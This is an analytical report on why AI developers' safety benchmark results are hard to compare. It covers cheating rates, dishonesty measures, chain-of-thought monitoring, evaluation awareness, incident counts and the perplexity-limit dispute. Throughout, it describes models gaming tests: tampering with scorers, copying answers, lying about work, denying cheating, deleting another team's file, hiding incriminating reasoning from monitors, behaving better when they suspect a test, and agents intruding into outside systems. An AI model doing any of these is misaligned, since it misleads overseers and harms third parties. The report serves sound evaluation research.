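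OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated workplaces show how a developer's choice of test conditions can reverse a ranking. Each agent had to use email, sales software and other applications without making unauthorised purchases or leaking data. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user for approval.

| Misaligned outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
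|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Terra does better than Sol in both columns. But if the two models came from rival companies, and only Sol's developer had tested with the policy, readers would compare 13.5% with 8.0% and choose Sol.

### Two measures of dishonesty

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure whether a model misleads people about its coding work. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to elicit dishonesty, removed the usual instructions that discourage it, and checked final responses for false claims, such as claiming to have tested something the model had not. OpenAI reports that Sol's rate was four times Astra's. Digital Applied cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 14-fold difference.

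These ratios do not show which company's new model is more honest. A fourfold improvement could be a drop in the rate of dishonesty from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. Comparing each new model with its predecessor also favors a company whose previous model was very dishonest, because that company had more room to improve. Even with absolute rates from both companies, comparing the models would require knowing how often each set of tasks gave the model a reason to lie.

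### What the denominator changes

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that can mislead readers who do not check its denominator. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 180 |
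| Declined | 80 | 420 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |

P has twice Q's hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers, and its answers are more likely to be right. The rate shows how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often users will see a mistake. It can also rise when a model improves. If P learned the answers to the 80 questions it had declined, its hallucination rate would go from 60% to 100%, although it would give no more wrong answers than before.

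The same problem affects figures for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and looked for runs in which a model had found the answer online or taken it from the test's own files. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all attempts ended in a cheated pass. Earlier audits by other groups had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs on one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. These figures differ partly because their denominators differ, but also because Kouremetis audited every run individually, and a less thorough audit will find less cheating.

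Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest warning reduced his measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Some of those four increases may be due to chance, because the total of 1,518 runs works out at one run of each exercise for each model and prompt, or only 23 runs behind each figure. The overall fall is much better supported, and it means that two developers' cheating rates are comparable only if they gave their models similar warnings.

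### Rates on the developer's own traffic

A customer may care more about how often a model fails in ordinary use than about its results on adversarial tests. Developers can measure this rate because they have records of real conversations, but tests built from such conversations do not always measure it. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from challenging examples that its existing models handled badly, and its test of factual errors from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. It warns that neither gives the failure rate in normal use.

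OpenAI compared Sol and Astra in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had each model produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%) and Astra received 34 (0.063%), or 53% fewer. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

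This is a good way to compare the two models because they faced the same tasks, but the absolute rate depends heavily on which flag levels OpenAI counted. Astra also had flags at levels 1 and 2 in 13.62% of tasks, so counting every flag would make its rate more than 200 times as high. Even a rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 serious flags in every million tasks.

The monitor may also account for part of the fall. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the flags would have fallen by 53% without any change in behaviour. That scenario is probably too pessimistic, because a monitor can recognise highly destructive actions without reading the chain of thought,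 but some of the apparent improvement could still be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Another company could not compare its rate with OpenAI's 0.063% unless its users asked for similar things and it counted the same kinds of tasks. OpenAI counted only tasks in which the agent used at least one tool. If a rival with an equally safe agent also counted simple conversations, which made up half its total and never led to serious misbehaviour, it would report about 0.03%. Rates measured on user traffic are good for estimating how often a company's own users will have a problem, and for comparing models on the same traffic, but poor for ranking companies.

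### Giving rival models the same test

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for hallucination, scheming and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users and helping with misuse. Both companies relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests.

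In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more errors. Which company's models did better depends on how much a user minds an unanswered question. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. The result for o3 and o4-mini is especially credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to favour them.

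The exchange removed differences in prompts and grading within each test, but not the advantage of familiarity. A company knows how to get the best results from its own models and may have trained them on problems similar to its tests. It may also have designed those tests around its models' known weaknesses, which would put those models at a disadvantage.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that government testers at AISI gave five leading models the same kind of hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The problem was therefore not limited to one company, but finding at least one case of cheating in every model does not show which model cheats most.

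### The Gray Swan tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes the broadest of these comparisons. Its cheating test gives 20 models 25 scenarios in which an agent could complete an ordinary task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary to finish the task. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

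| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be luck, but smaller gaps are less certain. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same score as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If Neon's score is about as uncertain, the 3.9-point gap between Neon and Opus 5.5 has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario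 might narrow that margin.

Results also vary within each company. Google's scores range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Customers are therefore better off comparing individual models than relying on a developer's reputation. A good score on cheating also does not guarantee a good score on other hazards. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results for prompt injection, ahead of the models that cheated least. At the other extreme, attackers had a 94.3% chance of breaking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attacks.

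Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers training on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. For example, some people might call deleting the other team's file careless rather than cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, who could learn what kinds of scenario it tends to use. It is developing 12 more tests with Nvidia, though Nemotron's poor result doesn't suggest that this has made Gray Swan lenient.

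The same test can be weak or strong depending on who runs it. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people tried to make models break their rules, and only 1,179 succeeded at least once. A developer that hired only testers who had failed could conclude that its models were unbreakable. Outside testers are also short of time. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes a source saying that independent evaluators' time with unreleased models has fallen from about five weeks to as little as five days.

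### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use, which can make its developer's results look too good. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

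cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a similar figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The two measures are quite different, though. Apollo counted cases in which Astra expressed its suspicion in its reasoning. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and counted cases in which awareness of a test seemed to affect a specific choice. The similarity between 41.1% and 43% is therefore a coincidence, and neither company's model is known to be harder to fool. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card hardly estimates how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

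If a model behaves well in some runs only because it suspects a test, evaluators can roughly correct its measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of all runs and misbehaves in 1% of all runs, but only when it has no suspicion. Its rate in the unsuspecting runs is 2%, twice the measured rate. This calculation fails if the model has suspicions it doesn't express, or if it recognises as tests exactly the scenarios that would otherwise tempt it. In that case, it could show no misbehaviour in the test and still misbehave in real use.

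When OpenAI excluded the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed suspicion does not explain Astra's advantage in this comparison. Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it may have attacked outside targets partly because it thought they were not real. AISI does not yet know how much this affected the results, but notes that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

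### What incident reports can show

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. These incidents happened in the real world, so as evidence they avoid some of the weaknesses of simulated tests. But the number of incidents each company reports depends on how much it tested, how dangerous the tests were and how thoroughly it looked for incidents afterwards.

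In July, OpenAI disclosed its incident, in which agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then reviewed records of its earlier tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's count of known incidents rose from zero to three because it had searched, not because its models had just become more dangerous. A company may therefore report no incidents because its models are safer or because it hasn't searched for any.

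The expected count is

incidents reported = test runs × incidents per run × share of runs reviewed × share of incidents that reviewers recognise

Suppose two companies' models both enter an outside system once in every 50,000 runs. The first company does 200,000 runs, reviews them all and reports four incidents. The second does a million runs and has 20 incidents, but it reviews only 5% of the runs and probably reports about one. The more careful company looks worse because it reports about four times as many incidents, even though the two models are equally safe.

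Companies also have to decide what counts as one incident. OpenAI's single incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Faisal, so the counts of one at OpenAI and three at Anthropic don't show whose incidents were more serious. It is also unclear whose total should include incidents in tests run by others. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents based on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation.

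Test conditions also differ from normal use. Axios reports that OpenAI had deliberately made its models' cybersecurity safeguards weaker in the test environment than in the public versions. Companies need to reduce safeguards to find out what their models can do, but doing so makes incidents more likely. If customers or regulators ranked companies by incident count, they would reward those that avoided difficult tests or did not review them. California's disengagement reports could similarly reward companies that did their hardest driving outside the state.

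Incident reports are more useful for showing that a failure can happen and for designing better tests. OpenAI developed its honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident, and AISI based its simulated exercises on cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Other companies, including those that have reported no incidents, could run both tests on their own models.

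## What would make developers' results comparable?

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish more about the tests they already run. Stronger remedies add shared tasks, a shared harness or outside testers. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued over whether the whole industry could use a single measure.

### Publishing more about existing tests

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses operating data to compare AI systems should first write an *evaluation contract*, a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim, such as "our robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than a rival's in downtown San Francisco", and then asks what data would support it. The contract defines the ability in question and explains why the measured outcome represents it. It also specifies the exposure, the operating domain, how people recorded and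 classified events, and who had access to the data and checked the analysis.

Developers should settle these points before they deploy a system, because they often can't recover missing data later. A robotaxi company that never recorded its miles by type of road can't calculate a freeway crash rate. Lin and colleagues point out that the developer usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. They recommend audits, independent replication and controlled access to data, rather than excluding developers from the analysis.

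The contract is an untested concept, and it can't make two results comparable by itself. If two developers wrote excellent contracts for different domains, readers would know why they couldn't compare the results, but they would need the data in this table to adjust for the differences.

| What a developer publishes | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|
| Task mix | Compare the total with what an older model would score on the same mix |
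| Exposure for each kind of task or road | Calculate rates and margins of error, and check for overlap |
| Results for each kind of task | Recompute two systems' scores for a common mix |
| Exclusions, and a list of every test run | Bound the effect of missing tasks, and correct for publishing only the best results |
| Outcome rule, with a record of each event | Recount both systems' failures under one rule |
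| Harness, limits and number of attempts | Repeat the test, and sometimes separate the model from its harness |
| Results for each task | Use item response theory, or regroup tasks that developers labelled differently |

The first example shows how much some of these fields help a comparison. Developer A's system scored 85% on a test with 10% hard tasks, and developer B's scored 63.5% on a test with 70% hard tasks. Suppose an outsider knows only these figures and assumes that each system does at least as well on easy tasks as on hard ones. On a test split evenly between easy and hard tasks, A could then score anywhere from 47% to 85%, and B anywhere from 63.5% to 74%, so the outsider can't tell which is better. If both developers also publish their success rates on each kind of task, the outsider can calculate scores of 65% for A and 72.5% for B, apart from sampling error.

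Most of this information takes little effort to publish because developers already have it. They need to be more careful with results for each task, but can publish them under task numbers without revealing the tasks. Reporting standards are meant to make such disclosure routine. STREAM, for example, covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and calls for developers to report how they built and graded the test and how well people did on it.

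Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to trace every score to the exact test behind it. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on advanced questions from a 500-question version, as measured by Artificial Analysis. In their collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure were missing at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some developers may have described their settings in documents that the collection doesn't capture, but readers would have to find those documents themselves.

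### Adding a shared model or shared tasks

Developers can't compare results from two tests that have no task or system in common, even if they disclose everything about both. The easiest solution is for every developer to run the same older model on its own test and publish that score too. This gives the results a common reference while keeping the tasks private.

This gives developers a reason to run the older model badly, because a low score for it makes their test look harder. In the earlier example of tests X and Y, B led A by 0.41 log-odds because the older model C solved 50% of X but only 20% of Y. If a better harness had let C solve 30% of Y, A would have led by 0.13. An outsider would therefore have to run the older model or at least check its setup.

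Every developer can keep its private test and add the same set of shared tasks, called anchor tasks. Each developer runs its own system, so it has an incentive to get good results from it. If no other system takes a developer's private test, a high score on it could mean either that the system is capable or that the tasks are easy, so only the anchor tasks provide evidence about which developer's system is better. The private test can make the comparison more precise only if other models, such as the developer's older ones, take both sets of tasks.

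Bulut showed that a set of anchor tasks can be small if an evaluator chooses them well. His adaptive test starts with an estimate of an agent's ability and gives the agent the task whose difficulty is closest to it. After each success or failure, the test updates the estimate and picks the next task the same way. The agent has about an even chance of solving each task, so every result is informative. Bulut replayed the test on published results from SWE-bench Verified, using task difficulties estimated from other runs, and compared it with choosing tasks at random.

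| Tasks attempted | Correlation with ability on all 500 tasks, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Bulut could predict an agent's score on all 500 tasks from 25 adaptively chosen ones, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. The plain success rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points. A full run can cost hundreds of dollars, so running only 25 tasks saves a lot of money.

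However, a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that 25 tasks can separate agents with similar scores. Bulut's agents had solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks, and even a crude test can put such different agents roughly in order. If two agents each took 25 adaptive tasks and the errors were independent, the estimated gap between them would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Halving that margin would take roughly 100 tasks each. The method also requires knowing how difficult each task is, which Bulut estimated from 166 runs of the full benchmark. Many systems would have to attempt every task in a new anchor set before anyone could use a short version.

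Training on anchor tasks can do more damage than training on an ordinary benchmark, because it distorts every comparison that depends on those tasks. An agent that would otherwise solve half of 25 anchor tasks could gain as much as B's lead over A if its developer trained it on five of them.

Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to this. If every test starts from the same guess about the agent's ability, every agent gets the same first task, and agents of similar ability get many of the same later tasks. Choosing at random among several suitable tasks would help. It would also help to have an outsider hold the tasks and replace them regularly. But developers would then have to give that outsider access to unreleased models, and readers could not check whether the tasks were fair.

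### A reference harness or each developer's best?

Terminal-Bench 2.0 standardises the test procedure but lets developers choose their harness. One evaluation program runs every submission on the same 89 tasks, usually five times each. The benchmark's reference harness, Terminus 2, accounts for 33 of the 143 runs that Bulut studied. Running each task five times more than halves the effect of luck on its result, but the sample of the work people do in a terminal is still 89 tasks.

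Running language models in the same reference harness is the best way to compare them, because no developer can gain an advantage from better tools, more retries or a longer time limit. It also helps to separate the models' abilities from those of their harnesses.

Customers usually buy a finished agent, which is a reason to let developers use their best setup. A developer may have trained its model to use tools that the reference harness doesn't offer. Bulut estimated that on Terminal-Bench, the effect of a particular pairing of model and harness was typically about 0.3 log-odds. Two equally able models could therefore easily score 0.4 log-odds apart in the same harness, the difference between solving 50% and 60% of moderately hard tasks. The true effect is probably smaller, because the estimate also includes chance and unrecorded differences between versions.

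Developers could publish each agent's score in both a reference harness and the developer's own harness. Suppose one agent scores 70% in the reference harness and 80% in its own, while a rival scores 74% and 76%. The first developer has the better product, at 80%, even though the rival's model does better in the reference harness. If the first developer published only its reference score and the rival published only the score from its own harness, readers would compare 70% with 76% and choose the wrong product.

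Bulut recommends running every new model in a reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness. He still advises users to test a model in the harness they plan to use. A reference harness needs updating as models change, and each update can break comparisons with older scores, as Epoch's upgrade in February 2026 showed.

### Outside testers and compulsory data

A developer that runs a shared test itself can still run it several times and publish only the best result, or publish nothing. Preventing that requires either a rule that forces developers to report or a tester they don't control.

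For robotaxis, the most useful rule would be compulsory mileage reporting. IIHS notes that the federal crash database was mainly meant for tracking defects and enforcing recalls, which helps explain why it is poorly suited to comparing crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system could not support continuous monitoring as robotaxi services expand. The monthly mileage by location that IIHS has requested would let outsiders calculate crash rates for Zoox and Tesla as well as Waymo, and compare companies within the same city. They would also need mileage by speed limit and hour to compare driving on similar streets at similar times of day. The main drawback for companies would be that rivals could see where they were expanding.

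Laws in the European Union and California require some AI developers to document their tests, but not to make the results comparable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't prescribe a common set of tasks, and the detailed documentation goes to regulators, not the public. The United States has no federal equivalent, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Two developers could obey both laws while using different tasks, harnesses and outcome rules.

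Company leaders have moved towards accepting outside tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all wanted independent scrutiny of frontier models before release, instead of the industry's old practice of self-reporting. They also favoured bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems.

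Governments already have evaluators that could run common tests, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on 19 benchmarks. A single evaluator can use the same tasks, harness and grader for every company, and can publish bad results as well as good ones. But CAISI's independence from the developers did not make it neutral between American and Chinese companies, so it is important that government evaluators also publish their methods and their results for each task.

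Outside testing leaves some problems unsolved too. An evaluator may know how to get good results from one company's models but not another's, and a few days of access may be too short to learn. If testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse it or agree only to tests on which it expects to do well. A law requiring developers to give every evaluator the same access for the same length of time would reduce these differences, but it wouldn't stop models from detecting that they were being tested.

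### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that needs no harness or set of tasks. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later practise tasks such as coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage. For a text of N tokens,

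loss = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability the model gave each actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Developers could agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, later called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter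 than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Perplexity has advantages as a common measure. It doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as success, and models don't reach a perfect score after a year or two, as they do on many benchmarks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

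On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the two companies each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not the figures.

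The difference in units is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 500. One divides the text into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. The other uses 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Both have a loss of 0.5 per character.

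Because developers' data differ, they would need to test their models on the same text. Computer code, for example, may be easier to predict than conversation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared text. It would have to stay secret or be newly written, since a model that had memorised it would predict it too well.

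A harder problem is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on a measure of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

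In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Pretraining then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

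Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure. Companies usually want good scores, but a company facing a limit would want its perplexity to look bad. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but might find it harder to judge a new way of dividing text into tokens or a different training objective. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a third party enforces it, because they expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rules.

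Kaplan's third concern was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier for alignment. He wants developers to also track models' capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to what a regulator needs to know, but they again require developers to choose tasks, harnesses and outcome rules, which measuring perplexity does not.

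Mowshowitz would accept figures that can't yet be compared between companies, because the trend within each company is already informative. Tracking that trend is a reasonable use of perplexity for now. California's disengagement reports were similarly better for following one company than for ranking several.

### A common test or a relevant one?

Developers can't solve the whole problem by agreeing on one test, as the perplexity dispute shows. Any developer can measure how well its model predicts a shared text, but few customers buy a model for that. Tests that resemble customers' work are more relevant, but developers have less reason to choose the same ones.

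A customer's uncertainty about the gap between two systems has two main parts. The measured gap may be wrong because the tests differed or the samples were small, and the gap on the customer's own work may differ from the gap on the test. If the two errors are independent,

total margin = √(margin of the measured gap² + margin for the change of task²)

Suppose a hospital wants to compare two systems for summarising patients' records. The margins below are invented but show how the two errors combine.

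| Test | Margin of the measured gap | Margin for the change of task | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems take the same general exam | 3 points | 12 points | 12.4 points |
| Each developer uses its own hospital test | 10 points | 4 points | 10.8 points |
| Both systems take the same hospital test | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |

The hospital learns slightly more from the developers' separate tests than from the general exam, even though the exam is fairer. Adding questions to the exam could never reduce its total margin below 12 points. The shared hospital test is much better than either, but it would be of little use to a bank. Somebody would have to build, protect and regularly replace a similar test for every important kind of work.
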